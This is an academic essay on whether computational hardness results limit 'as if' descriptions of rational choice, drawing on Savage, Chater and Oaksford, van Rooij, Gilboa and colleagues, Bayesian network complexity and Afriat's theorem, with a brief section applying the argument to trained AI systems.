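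People instead confine their attention to artificially small worlds, like that of the omelet, and apply the theory there. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. He considered his theory "crude and shallow" as a prediction of behavior, though practical in suitably limited domains. He compared it to logic, which often lets us predict that people will believe the consequences of what they already believe. But people don't believe every consequence of the axioms of mathematics, or they could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. He mainly wanted to use the theory to check his own decisions for consistency.

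Someone who thinks that complexity limits only the calculation can accept all of this, because Savage's complaint is about making the plan. But his concession narrows the range of cases where the as-if description is plausible. A person may choose perfectly within each small world even though no single utility function fits all of those choices.

### Birds and aerodynamics

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford brought the argument into cognitive science and applied it explicitly to computational complexity. They were answering critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, who had argued in 1996 that classical theories of rationality require the mind to be a "supercalculator" and proposed that people use quick rules instead. One such rule, Take-the-Best, can be used to judge which of two German cities is larger. People who recognize only one of the cities pick that one.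 Otherwise, they go through features such as having a soccer team, starting with the most informative, until they find one that only one of the cities has, and they pick that city. In a test on real cities, the rule did as well as linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the features together.

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, reply that the critics have confused two claims. "Rational calculation" is the view that the mind works by carrying out operations of logic, probability theory or decision theory. "Rational description" is the view that behavior approximately matches the results of such operations, however the mind produces it. Similarly, a bird's wing may be close to the best aerodynamic design, which helps to explain its shape, even though no bird calculated the design. Chater and colleagues think that economists, zoologists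 and most psychologists are committed only to rational description.

They follow a method called rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. A researcher specifies the goals of some part of the mind, models the environment it is adapted to, makes minimal assumptions about its computing limits, and derives the behavior that would best achieve those goals. The researcher then compares that behavior with what people do and refines the model. Chater and colleagues treat the step about computing limits as optional.

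They admit that the derivation is typically intractable for complex problems, but say that once we understand rational explanation as description, "these concerns about computational complexity disappear". Aerodynamics explains how birds fly, and birds can fly even if its calculations are intractable. Similarly, people need algorithms that succeed, but they don't need to be able to do the calculations that would prove this success. For example, someone who uses Take-the-Best doesn't have to compare it with linear regression.

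The inference has three steps:

1. A hardness result is about how long a calculation takes.
2. An as-if description attributes choices to an agent but doesn't attribute any calculation to it.
3. Therefore, a hardness result can't contradict an as-if description.

The second step is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first. Hardness results do concern calculation, but they apply to every procedure that gives the right answers, including those that don't use utilities or probabilities. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) challenge the first step in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, where they consider five possible meanings of "as if" and conclude that none avoids intractability.

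Chater and Oaksford limit their own claim in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* (2000). They acknowledge that an agent whose behavior adapts flexibly to its circumstances may have to do some calculation on the spot, and that this calculation may be intractable. According to two leading theories of vision, for example, the visual system looks for the simplest or the most likely interpretation of a scene. Finding that interpretation is intractable, so Chater and Oaksford conclude that the visual system can only approximate it.

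They also suggest that an agent can often replace an intractable goal with a tractable one. Nobody can work out which chess move gives the best chance of winning, but a player may be able to work out how best to control the middle of the board. An animal that gathers as much food as it can will usually do well at spreading its genes. In such cases the agent may be optimizing something, but it is only approximately right to say that it maximizes its chance of winning or its reproductive success.

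*Identifying the optimal response is not a necessary step toward explaining function*, a published reply to Oaksford and Chater, argues that researchers can explain why a mental process works without finding the optimum. Chater and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a rule's success remains unexplained until someone compares the rule with a rational standard. If the reply is right, researchers lose one reason to describe the process as maximizing anything.

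### Training as the optimizer

The argument also applies to AI. Developers optimize a neural network during training by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its score on a large set of tasks. The trained system then applies those parameters to new inputs, without having to represent a utility function or compare options. Training plays the role that natural selection played for the bird's wing and that competition plays for Friedman's firms. On this view, a theorem about how long it takes to calculate expected utilities is irrelevant to the system's behavior, just as the difficulty of aerodynamics is irrelevant to a bird's flight.

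Chater and Oaksford make a similar point about people and animals, whose good behavior may come from evolution or long learning rather than from working out the best solution on the spot. Van Rooij and colleagues think this could mean two things. Evolution or learning may have given the agent a rule of behavior, which it still has to apply to each new input, and that may be hard. Or the agent may already have the best response to every input stored, so that it only has to look it up. This would avoid the hard calculation, but they find it implausible for most mental abilities, because people can deal with an unlimited variety of new sentences, objects and arguments.

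Trained AI systems face the same difficulty. The restricted 20-city travelling-salesman problem described earlier has 10¹⁹⁰ cases, so training a system on a trillion of them would cover almost none. The system would have to generalize to the rest, and good results on the trillion would be evidence mainly about similar cases. The parallel with Friedman's firms is therefore most convincing where a system faces the kinds of choices that developers trained and tested it on.

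### Whether utilities are real

How much an as-if description can explain depends on what utilities are. According to Chater and colleagues, many nineteenth-century theorists thought of utility as a psychological quantity that people try to maximize, which implies that people do at least some calculating. After Paul Samuelson's work in 1937, economists increasingly defined utility by people's patterns of choice. Savage likewise insisted that a person's preferences should be judged by their decisions, not by introspection. He tested for indifference by adding a small bonus to one option, but admitted that this test is not entirely satisfactory, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

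Philosophers more often hold that utilities and degrees of belief are real states of mind, as Okasha noted. One reason is that people use them to explain choices. If utility only summarizes someone's preferences, saying that she took the umbrella because doing so had the higher expected utility adds little to saying that she preferred to take it. But the example of the agent that squares probabilities shows that choices alone can't reveal which utilities, if any, a person really has.

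A realist about utilities need not think that people calculate rationally, because a person could have definite desires and still choose by habit. But a realist who thinks that an agent's utilities cause it to choose like a maximizer has to explain how. Suppose an agent has a stored utility for each of 30 items, the utility of a combination is the sum of its items' utilities, and the agent can afford only some of the items. There are about a billion combinations. Some process has to lead from the 30 stored utilities to the best affordable combination, and it is fair to ask how long that process takes.

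A theorist who treats utilities as a summary of preferences doesn't have to answer that question, so this view suits the claim that complexity limits only the calculation. But a summary of past choices doesn't by itself give a reason to expect the next choice to fit. The quarter-rule agent's choices matched square-root utilities perfectly until the odds changed. The theorist needs another reason to expect the pattern to continue, such as selection or training, and that reason has to apply to the new choices as well as the old.

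### Where the predictions fail

Friedman judged theories by how accurately they predict, so the most direct reply is that the predictions are wrong. Simon held that they often are when a gamble is not simple and transparent. In the symbol-guessing experiment, the only subjects he knew of who always guessed the common symbol were well-known game theorists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

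In 1976 Simon also cited two other bodies of work on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. Suppose 10 percent of people have some condition, and a test for it gives the right result 80 percent of the time, whether or not a person has it. By the theorem, the chance that someone who tests positive has the condition is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent. A person who ignored how rare the condition is would say 80 percent, while one who hardly revised the starting figure would say close to 10 percent.

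Researchers have found that people can give new evidence too much weight or too little. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, subjects appeared to ignore the starting probabilities, and their estimates didn't depend on how reliable the new evidence was. Ward Edwards reviewed many other experiments in which people revised their estimates much less than Bayes' theorem requires. Simon concluded that people may overreact to evidence or neglect it, depending on exactly how the experiment is set up, and that their behavior in the more complex real world should vary at least as much.

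These experiments count against the as-if description of people, but they don't show that computational complexity is the cause. Simon noted that the problems were simple enough for the subjects to calculate the answers. Mistakes on problems that easy don't come from the limits that hardness theorems describe.

Chess is a better case for Simon, because players can't work out the best move in most positions. Studies of expert players found that they seldom consider as many as 100 continuations before moving. They recognize familiar patterns of pieces, remember what to do about them, and stop searching when a move seems good enough. The billiard example relies on experts having to come close to the best possible result, whereas a chess player can be an expert by being better than other people.

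Bobby Fischer in 1972 also played differently from Paul Morphy in 1861, although both wanted to win and the board was the same. Simon attributed much of the difference to what chess players had learned in between. A theory based only on a player's goal and situation can't explain it. Except in simple cases, Simon thought, we can't predict what a mind will do without knowing what information it has, how it represents the problem and which algorithms it can use.

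Chater and colleagues list some replies that economists give in defense of expected utility: individual errors may cancel out in a large group, people may learn from their mistakes, and competitive markets may eliminate those who don't. The first reply doesn't help predict what a single agent will do, and it fails even for groups if everyone errs in the same direction. The dispute about the theory's predictions has also continued since Simon. In *Risky Curves* (2014), the economists Daniel Friedman, Isaac and colleagues question how well expected utility describes and predicts behavior.

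Chater and Oaksford reply that laboratory tasks are unnatural, so researchers may be judging people by the wrong standard. Their main example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. People are asked which cards they should turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Logically, the answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In one experiment that Chater and Oaksford cite, 4 percent of people chose those two cards, while 46 percent chose A and 2.

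Chater and Oaksford argue that people treat the puzzle as a search for useful evidence, as they would in everyday life. Suppose someone wants to know whether eating tripe always makes people sick, and that 1 percent of people have eaten tripe and 5 percent are sick. If the rule is true, 20 percent of sick people will have eaten tripe, but if tripe and sickness are unrelated, only 1 percent will. Asking sick people what they ate is therefore much more informative than asking healthy people, because at least 99 percent of healthy people will say they haven't eaten tripe in either case. Choosing the 2, which corresponds to asking the sick, is then more sensible than choosing the 7.

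Chater and Oaksford acknowledge that this defense is risky because, with enough ingenuity, one can find a goal that makes almost any behavior look rational. They answer that an explanation based on such a goal must also be simple, independently plausible and consistent with whatever else we know.

A defender could also settle for predicting results. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict any of its moves or knowing how it chooses them. Simon's examples are not evidence against that kind of prediction. But the prediction requires only that the program play much better than the beginner, which it can do while often missing the best move.

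## The case that complexity limits behavior as well

Chater and Oaksford's defense works only if hardness results concern how an agent calculates and not what it does. Van Rooij and colleagues deny this because NP-hardness is a property of a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as a choice rule, and not of any particular method of computing it.

Suppose that finding the best option in some domain is NP-hard, and that an agent quickly picks the best option from every menu in it. Anyone could then solve an NP-hard problem quickly by writing it as a menu and seeing what the agent chooses. If no fast method exists for such problems, no agent fits this description, and any agent must sometimes be extremely slow or pick something other than the best option. The argument uses only the agent's choices and how long they take, so it applies whether the agent chooses using a utility function, a neural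 network or a set of habits.

This argument does not rule out the quarter-rule agent, because finding the better option on an even-chance menu takes only one division. It applies only where the choices themselves are hard to find, as they are in ordinary shopping.

### Shopping as a hard problem

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, imagine a consumer who wants a set of electronic products that together have certain features. A bundle has utility 1 if it has all of these features and 0 otherwise. Nothing is uncertain, so a bundle's expected utility is just its utility. The table below gives a small example of this kind, in which each product costs $100 and the consumer has $200.

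| Product | Phone | Text | E-mail | Music | Internet | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 2 | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| 5 | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |

Of the ten possible pairs, only products 1 and 2 work. Anyone can find that pair by trying all ten, but 50 products allow 2⁵⁰ bundles, or about 10¹⁵. As Gilboa and colleagues stress, a large number of options doesn't by itself make a problem hard. If each product had a fixed value and all prices were equal, the consumer could buy the most valuable products until the money ran out, without comparing bundles. But here, a product's value depends on what else is in the bundle.

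Computer scientists call this problem set cover. Given a list of elements and some subsets of it, the task is to decide whether t of the subsets together contain every element. In *The Complexity of the Consumer Problem and Mental Accounting*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) turn set cover into a consumer's problem by treating the elements as features and the subsets as products, with every price set to 1 and the budget set to t. Set cover is NP-hard, so the consumer's problem is too.

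The result doesn't require all-or-nothing tastes. A consumer's utility could instead be calculated by counting how many of the purchased products have each feature and multiplying the counts. Products 1 and 2 score 1, while products 1 and 3 score 0 because neither stores photos. This utility function meets the usual textbook conditions: it has no jumps, it never falls when the consumer gets more, and a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Deciding whether a consumer with such a function can reach a given utility is still NP-hard, because the consumer can't buy fractions of goods.

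### John's car

Gilboa and colleagues use a story about John to illustrate how this could affect behavior. He spends slightly over $3 each day on a latte and a newspaper. He tells his friend Mary that he dislikes public transportation but can't afford a car. Mary has just bought a small one for $99 a month. John knows such deals exist but says he can't spare another $99. Mary points out that he could if he gave up the latte and the newspaper, and John buys the car.

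Mary told John nothing new about prices, loans or cars, and his income and tastes stayed the same. Yet he first chose coffee and the bus when he could have afforded the car, and then chose the car on the same budget. A single utility function can fit both choices only if John is exactly indifferent between them, and in that case he would have had no reason to welcome Mary's suggestion. The as-if description therefore fails to describe John's observable choices, however he made them.

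John can still be described as choosing the best option each time if his menu is limited to the bundles he had thought of. But to apply that description, an observer would have to know which bundles those were, and as-if descriptions were supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

Gilboa and colleagues think John's mistake is unlike the many mistakes that disappear once someone states the problem clearly. John can correct the omission that Mary noticed, but he can't go through every bundle he could afford, so he can't be sure of avoiding similar omissions. He also didn't need to try out a car to learn his own tastes. One remark was enough because a solution to a problem in NP can be hard to find but easy to check.

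The same peculiarity leads to a prediction about imitation. If people copy their neighbors to fit in, or because a popular product is probably good, they should copy more as more neighbors adopt it. If they copy because the idea had never occurred to them, only the first neighbor to adopt it should influence them. Learning of the idea would not help a consumer who already had the best bundle.

People may also cope with the difficulty by splitting their income into separate budgets, which economists call mental accounting. This shortcut can change what they buy as well as how they decide. John may have filed coffee under small daily expenses and cars under large single ones, and so never weighed one against the other. The 2009 paper retells an example by the economist Richard Thaler, in which a man likes a $125 cashmere sweater but doesn't buy it because he thinks it is too extravagant. Later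 that month his wife gives it to him for his birthday and he is delighted, although the couple have only joint bank accounts.

These stories illustrate the theorem but don't test it. John could have found his swap by going down a list of his expenses, so NP-hardness doesn't explain why he missed it. It implies only that no practical routine would catch every omission. People also keep separate budgets for other reasons, such as self-control. Gilboa and colleagues answer that even a computer program that handled all of a consumer's purchases, with no lapses of will or memory, couldn't guarantee the best bundle.

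They add that the difficulty grows with wealth. A graduate student on $25,000 a year has little left after rent and food, and can plausibly compare the few remaining options. If she becomes a professor with a budget ten times as large, she faces far more bundles than she can imagine. Her choices may then depart from a maximizer's even though her tastes and intelligence haven't changed.

### Lists and formulas

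Whether the consumer's problem counts as hard depends on how one writes down the utility function, because hardness is defined by the number of steps relative to the length of the input. If the input listed every bundle with its utility, the consumer could read through the list and take the best affordable one. The number of steps would be proportional to the length of the list, so the problem would count as easy, but for 50 products the list would have 10¹⁵ entries. The result of Gilboa and colleagues assumes a short formula instead. They defend this as the more natural model, since people seem to work out what a bundle is worth from what the products can do rather than remembering a value for every bundle. That is a judgment about psychology that the theorem doesn't establish.

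A second doubt is whether the utility function belongs in the input, since each person has only one. Some functions are trivial to maximize. Someone who wants only as much as possible of product 1, for example, should spend everything on it. Evolution might also have given people both their tastes and quick ways of satisfying them. Gilboa and colleagues reply that in consumer theory the utility function reflects what each product does as well as what the person wants, since "product 1" is only a label. New products therefore change the function even if the person's wishes stay the same.

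In the features example, the consumer always wants every feature on the list, but the table of products varies. A rule that makes the same choices as a maximizer therefore has to work for each new table. An agent with simple preferences, or one that always faces the same few products, does not have this difficulty.

### Other routes to the same choices

Defenders of as-if explanations have given various accounts of how agents behave as if they had calculated. Van Rooij and colleagues sort these accounts into five readings and argue that each either remains subject to the hardness result or gives up the original description.

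On one reading, a physical process produces the right choices without computing anything. Soap film is a popular candidate for such a process. The Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, with extra junctions allowed. Soap film stretched between pegs forms short networks within seconds. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) discusses a paper that took this as proof that P equals NP, on the ground that an ordinary computer can simulate any classical physical system with at most a polynomial slowdown. Aaronson tried the experiment and found no reason to doubt the usual view that the film settles into a network that no small change would shorten, even if a quite different network is shorter. Sometimes the film formed triangular bubbles, which never occur in a shortest network.

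The premise about simulation is reasonable, and it weakens the defender's case. If a soap film, a brain or any other classical system solved an NP-hard problem quickly, a computer could do the same by simulating it. Van Rooij and colleagues note that hardness carries over to recurrent neural networks, and computer scientists don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either.

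Complexity still limits an agent that computes implicitly, by a process that looks nothing like decision theory. Some cognitive scientists model the mind as drawing random samples or spreading activation through a network, and they can prove that such processes converge on the optimal answer given unlimited resources, but real agents have limited resources. Discovering a cleverer process would not remove the limit, because a hardness result applies to undiscovered procedures as well as known ones.

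Even if evolution or training has already given an agent a decision rule, the agent must still apply it. A consumer born with the rule "buy the cheapest set of products that has every feature" would still have to find that set in the table in front of her.

The fourth reading is that agents use heuristics, which are fast but sometimes wrong. The consumer could sensibly keep buying whichever product adds the most missing features. In the table above, the consumer would start with product 3, which has four of the six features. No single product has both of the remaining features, phone and photos, so the consumer runs out of money before getting all six, even though a different pair of products has them all.

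Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, show that every fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many inputs. If a heuristic failed on only finitely many, adding a table of corrections for those inputs would produce a method that was fast and always right, which is impossible for an NP-hard problem.

A larger toolbox of heuristics doesn't help either. Suppose the consumer had ten fast heuristics and, whenever a satisfactory bundle existed, at least one of them found one. She could run all ten, check each bundle and keep one that worked, which would again be a fast and exact method. For problems where checking is harder, van Rooij and colleagues prove that no fast procedure could reliably identify which heuristic had given the right answer.

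When a heuristic and a maximizer would choose differently, an observer has to predict one choice or the other. If the consumer buys product 3, the heuristic's choice rule gives the correct prediction and the maximizer's does not. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that researchers may keep the maximizing description as a working hypothesis until they find something better, but they object to treating its intractability as permanently irrelevant.

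### Three ways to be close

The fifth reading is that agents approximate the best choice. Unlike a mere heuristic, an approximation has a limit on how far off it can be. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish three kinds of limit. A travelling salesman's tour approximates the shortest tour in value if it is, say, at most 10 percent longer, even if it follows entirely different roads. It approximates the shortest tour in structure if the two share nearly all their roads, even if the few that differ make it far too long. A method approximates the shortest tour in expectation if it finds exactly that tour most of the time.

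Whether a fast method can get close to the best value depends on the problem. The agent described earlier, which chooses among combinations of 30 items, faces the knapsack problem. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, but fast methods can get within any chosen margin of the best value. Finding the largest group of people in a town who all know one another is harder to approximate. Unless P equals NP, no fast method for this problem has an approximation guarantee, meaning that it attains at least some fixed fraction of the best possible value on every input.

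The consumer's problem is also hard to approximate. With all-or-nothing tastes, her utility is either 0 or 1, so she can't settle for a value in between. If she may overspend instead, she can look for a bundle that has every feature and costs close to the minimum. But as Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler observe in *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation* (2015), fast methods can guarantee only a cost within a factor of about one plus the logarithm of the problem's size. For 1,000 features, that allows a bill almost eight times the minimum.

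Approximating the structure of a satisfactory bundle is no easier than finding one. Suppose a fast method always found a bundle that differed from a satisfactory one by at most two products. With 50 products, only 1,276 bundles are that close to the method's answer (the answer itself, 50 that differ from it by one product and 1,225 that differ by two). The consumer could check them all and find a satisfactory one. The number of bundles to check grows only with the square of the number of products, so this would again be a fast exact method, which can't exist if P differs from NP. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham prove the same for a large family of problems.

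The consumer can't rely on luck either. If a fast randomized method found a satisfactory bundle one time in ten on every input that had one, the consumer could run it 100 times and check each result. The chance that all 100 runs failed would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Computer scientists widely believe that no randomized method can solve NP-hard problems this reliably in polynomial time.

### When the probabilities are hard to find

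The consumer knew exactly what she would get. An agent that faces uncertainty must also choose as if it had the right probabilities, and those can be hard to find even when there are only two options.

Researchers often describe uncertain situations with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion possible combinations, but if each variable has at most two direct causes, the network needs at most 120 numbers. Even with such a compact description, inference, which means working out how likely one thing is given others, can still be hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard, which works by building a logic puzzle into the network.

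The puzzle, called satisfiability, is a list of clauses such as "a is false or b is true". The task is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. This becomes a question about probability if a fair coin toss sets each letter and a lamp lights exactly when the result satisfies every clause. The lamp then has a nonzero chance of lighting exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could compute that chance could solve the puzzle.

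Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probability is NP-hard, whether the estimate must be within a fixed percentage of the true value or within a fixed distance of it. Suppose the lamp also lights if a fault occurs, and that a fault is far less likely than any particular result of the coin tosses. If the lamp is on, there must have been a fault if the puzzle has no solution, and there almost certainly wasn't one if it does. The probability of a fault, given the light, is thus either 1 or close to 0, so even a rough estimate would show whether the puzzle has a solution. An agent deciding whether to pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if there was a fault has to determine which of the two it is to choose correctly.

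Explaining observations is just as hard. Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that, unless P equals NP, no fast method always finds the most probable explanation, even for several restricted shapes of network. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij showed in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that it is also NP-hard to find an explanation almost as probable as the best one, or even one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low.

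In 1997 Dagum and Luby also gave a fast randomized method for estimating probabilities in networks where no variable depends too sharply on its causes. The method works, for example, if the chance of a symptom ranges only from 1 to 5 percent whatever the causes are, because the largest value is only five times the smallest. The lamp violates this condition because its chance of lighting jumps from 0 to 1. Huggins concludes that inference becomes hard when variables are close to deterministic.

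### Restricting the domain

Van Rooij and colleagues want researchers to keep explaining behavior as rational, but to shrink the domain until finding the best choices is tractable. They compare this to explaining how a bird flies. The bird flies well in ordinary weather but would fail in a violent storm, so its wings explain its success only together with a description of the normal conditions. Likewise, a researcher who finds that a choice rule is NP-hard should look for limits that hold in the situations the agent normally faces, and then prove that the rule is tractable within those limits.

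The consumer's problem is manageable if the number of features is small. Ten features have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets. The consumer can record the cheapest way found so far to get each subset, and update these records as she considers each product. With 1,000 products, this takes about a million steps. Within this domain, she chooses as if she were maximizing. With 60 features, however, she would need more than 10¹⁸ records, so she would have to choose some other way.

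For Bayesian networks, a useful limit is on treewidth, a number that measures how tangled the connections are. Treewidth is low when most connections are local, as when two clusters of variables share only a single link. According to *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016), exact inference is tractable if treewidth is low and each variable has few possible values, but researchers know less about which limits make approximate inference tractable.

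Kwisthout and van Rooij describe a problem that is tractable only with both a restricted domain and an approximation. The agent wants the explanation that is most probable under the largest number of settings of the unobserved background variables. It can choose a setting at random, find the best explanation for that setting, repeat this several times and take a majority vote. If one explanation is best under 80 percent of the settings, the agent will identify it about 99 percent of the time with 11 votes. If it is best under only 51 percent, the agent needs more than 12,000 votes to be equally sure, and smaller majorities require far more. The method is therefore fast only if the background variables rarely change which explanation is best and the network has low treewidth. Even then, finding the answer with certainty remains intractable.

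Outside the restricted domain, any fast agent must depart from the original choice rule on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise the rule would have been tractable all along. This departure is certain, whereas the quarter-rule agent could have kept matching a maximizer when the odds changed and just happened not to. Good performance inside the domain is therefore no evidence that the agent would choose like a maximizer everywhere outside it.

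Researchers also have to specify the domain. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham warn that appeals to the "relevant" inputs can become circular if "relevant" just means whichever inputs the agent gets right. They ask for an independent reason to believe the agent meets only those inputs, and a proof that the choice rule is tractable for them.

### If hard cases are rare

A defender of the as-if description can accept all these theorems and reply that the hard cases rarely arise. Infinitely many failures can still be very rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven from one to a million. The faulty lamp example has a similar weakness. If its puzzle has 100 letters and no solution, the lamp lights only when there is a fault, which is so improbable that nobody should expect ever to see it.

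Gilboa and colleagues explain in the 2015 paper that worst-case results need no assumption about which inputs an agent will meet, while any statement about average cases does. Van Rooij and colleagues would say that someone who claims hard cases are rare has already replaced the original description with a narrower one, and needs evidence for it. That seems right, but someone who predicts failures in practice also needs evidence that hard menus occur, because the theorems alone give no reason to expect an agent to fail on any particular menu it will actually face.

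Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij would also expect fast methods to do well often, because in their view such methods succeed on the part of the domain where the problem is tractable. The success of these methods therefore doesn't settle whether complexity limits behavior. Kwisthout and van Rooij note that, in experiments, Bayesian models often predict people's behavior well on small, well-structured tasks, such as guessing where someone in a maze is heading. Almost any method can handle problems of that size, so these results don't show whether people would still match the models on problems as large as those of everyday life.

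### If near-optimal behavior is enough

The other way out is to claim only that the agent does nearly as well as a maximizer. The hardness results don't rule this out for the knapsack problem, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that the same may be true of other problems. But they regard these as exceptions, and want anyone who makes the claim to show that it holds for the problem at hand.

Lowering one's standards doesn't always make a problem easier. Suppose an agent gives up on satisfying every clause of a logic puzzle and aims for some lower number that it considers good enough. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham point out that this is still intractable in general. So is answering, with a guarantee of beating a coin toss, whether every clause can be satisfied. Nor does demanding a perfect answer in itself make a problem hard. If no clause mentions more than two variables, a fast method always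 decides correctly whether all the clauses can be true together.

Even where near-optimal choices are tractable, they support a weaker description of behavior than exact maximization would. An observer who knows that a salesman's tours are never more than 10 percent longer than the shortest can estimate his fuel bill but not predict his route, since a nearly shortest tour may share no roads with the shortest. Near-optimal choices may also violate the axioms of expected utility. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, goes further and argues that the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality mistakes what approximation means. However, a guarantee of near-optimal value may be enough for someone who only wants to know how well an agent will do.

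## The case that some utility function nearly always fits

The consumer who buys product 3 and then adds product 1 doesn't get photos, one of the six features she wants. She chose badly according to her all-or-nothing utility function. But an observer who saw only her receipt could suppose that she likes products 1 and 3 best, in which case her choice would maximize her utility.

The claim that an agent's choices fit some utility function is much weaker than the claim that the agent maximizes one named in advance. The hardness results for consumers concern the stronger claim. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011), in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, point out that consumer theory makes only the weaker one. The difference matters because, as they prove, if any utility function explains a record of purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximize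 on every budget.

### Fitting a function to a shopper

The economist Sydney Afriat published a construction in 1967 that shows why this is plausible. Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans by the pound in two different weeks.

| Week | Price of rice | Price of beans | What she buys | What she spends | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | 4 rice, 4 beans | $8 | $7 |
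| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 rice, 5 beans | $9 | $12 |

We assume she would always like a little more of something. Without an assumption like this, a utility function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases. In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had a dollar left, so the week 1 basket must have the higher utility. In week 2 she couldn't afford the week 1 basket, so her purchase that week doesn't contradict this ranking.

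She could have contradicted it. If rice had cost $1 and beans $3 in week 2, she would have spent $17 on that week's basket when the week 1 basket cost only $16. Each basket would then have to be better than the other. Contradictions can also run through a longer chain of purchases, and the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out both kinds. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies this axiom. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives short proofs. Checking the axiom is quick. For 1,000 purchases, it takes about a million cost comparisons and a search for circles among the results.

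Afriat also showed how to build the function. The observer gives each week's basket a utility and decides how much utility a dollar was worth that week. Here a utility of 1 for the week 1 basket, 0 for the week 2 basket and one unit per dollar will do. Any basket then gets a score from each week, which is the utility of the basket she bought that week plus the extra dollars the new basket would have cost at that week's prices. The utility of a basket is the lower of its two scores. For r pounds of rice and b pounds of beans, this comes to

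U(r, b) = the smaller of (r + b − 7) and (2r + b − 9)

The week 1 basket scores 1 and 3, so its utility is 1. The week 2 basket scores 0 both times, so its utility is 0. This function explains the purchases. Any basket she could have afforded in week 1 cost at most $8, so its week 1 score is at most 1, and its utility can't be higher than that. The basket she bought has a utility of 1, so nothing else within her budget was better. The same reasoning works for week 2. Afriat proved that suitable utilities and dollar values exist for any number of purchases, as long as the record contains no contradiction.

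The resulting function is easy to maximize. Given new prices and a new budget, the shopper needs to find the largest number t such that some affordable basket scores at least t by every past week's prices. These conditions are linear inequalities, so this is the same type of problem as Simon's diet problem, and fast methods can solve it.

Afriat's function is fast to maximize only if she can buy any fraction of a pound, but the hard problems for consumers involved goods sold only in whole units. For these goods, a cruder function works, at least when no past baskets tie. Suppose rice and beans come in sealed one-pound bags. The observer ranks each past basket above every other past basket she could have afforded when she bought it. The observer then compares any two baskets by the highest-ranked past basket that each contains, and breaks ties by the total number of bags. She can maximize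 this function by buying the highest-ranked past basket she can afford and spending any remaining money on whichever item is cheapest. This procedure reproduces both of her purchases.

### Why a good fit may predict little

Both functions fit the shopper's past purchases, but they predict different future ones. Suppose that in week 3 rice costs $1, beans cost $2, and the shopper has $13. Afriat's function implies she will buy 13 pounds of rice and no beans. The cruder function implies she will buy the week 1 basket for $12 and one more pound of rice. Nothing in the record favors either prediction. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam, 2012) treats prediction as a separate problem and examines how many past purchases one needs to learn a utility function that forecasts future ones accurately.

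Echenique, Golovin and Wierman conclude that computational constraints have "no empirical consequences for consumer choice theory." Requiring that utility functions be easy to maximize doesn't rule out any record that the theory allowed before. Economists already knew that this was true of another requirement, concavity. As Echenique (2019) notes in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, Afriat's theorem implies that any record that fits a utility function at all also fits a concave one, under which mixing two equally good baskets never gives a worse one.

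The theorem applies only if some utility function fits a shopper's purchases, and it doesn't show that a real shopper's purchases will meet that condition. John, for example, chose differently from the same budget before and after Mary mentioned the car. If complexity makes people overlook options as he did, it can produce records that no function fits.

The theorem also covers only finite records. Afriat's function gains another score with every purchase, so it can fit the data however the shopper makes her choices. A function that is easy to maximize can therefore match her choices on every observed menu but differ from them on menus nobody has tried. If she picked the best bundle from every possible menu for an NP-hard problem, and each menu had exactly one best bundle, any utility function that fitted her complete choice rule would pick the same bundles and be just as hard to maximize.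 Van Rooij's argument against fast exact maximizers therefore still holds.

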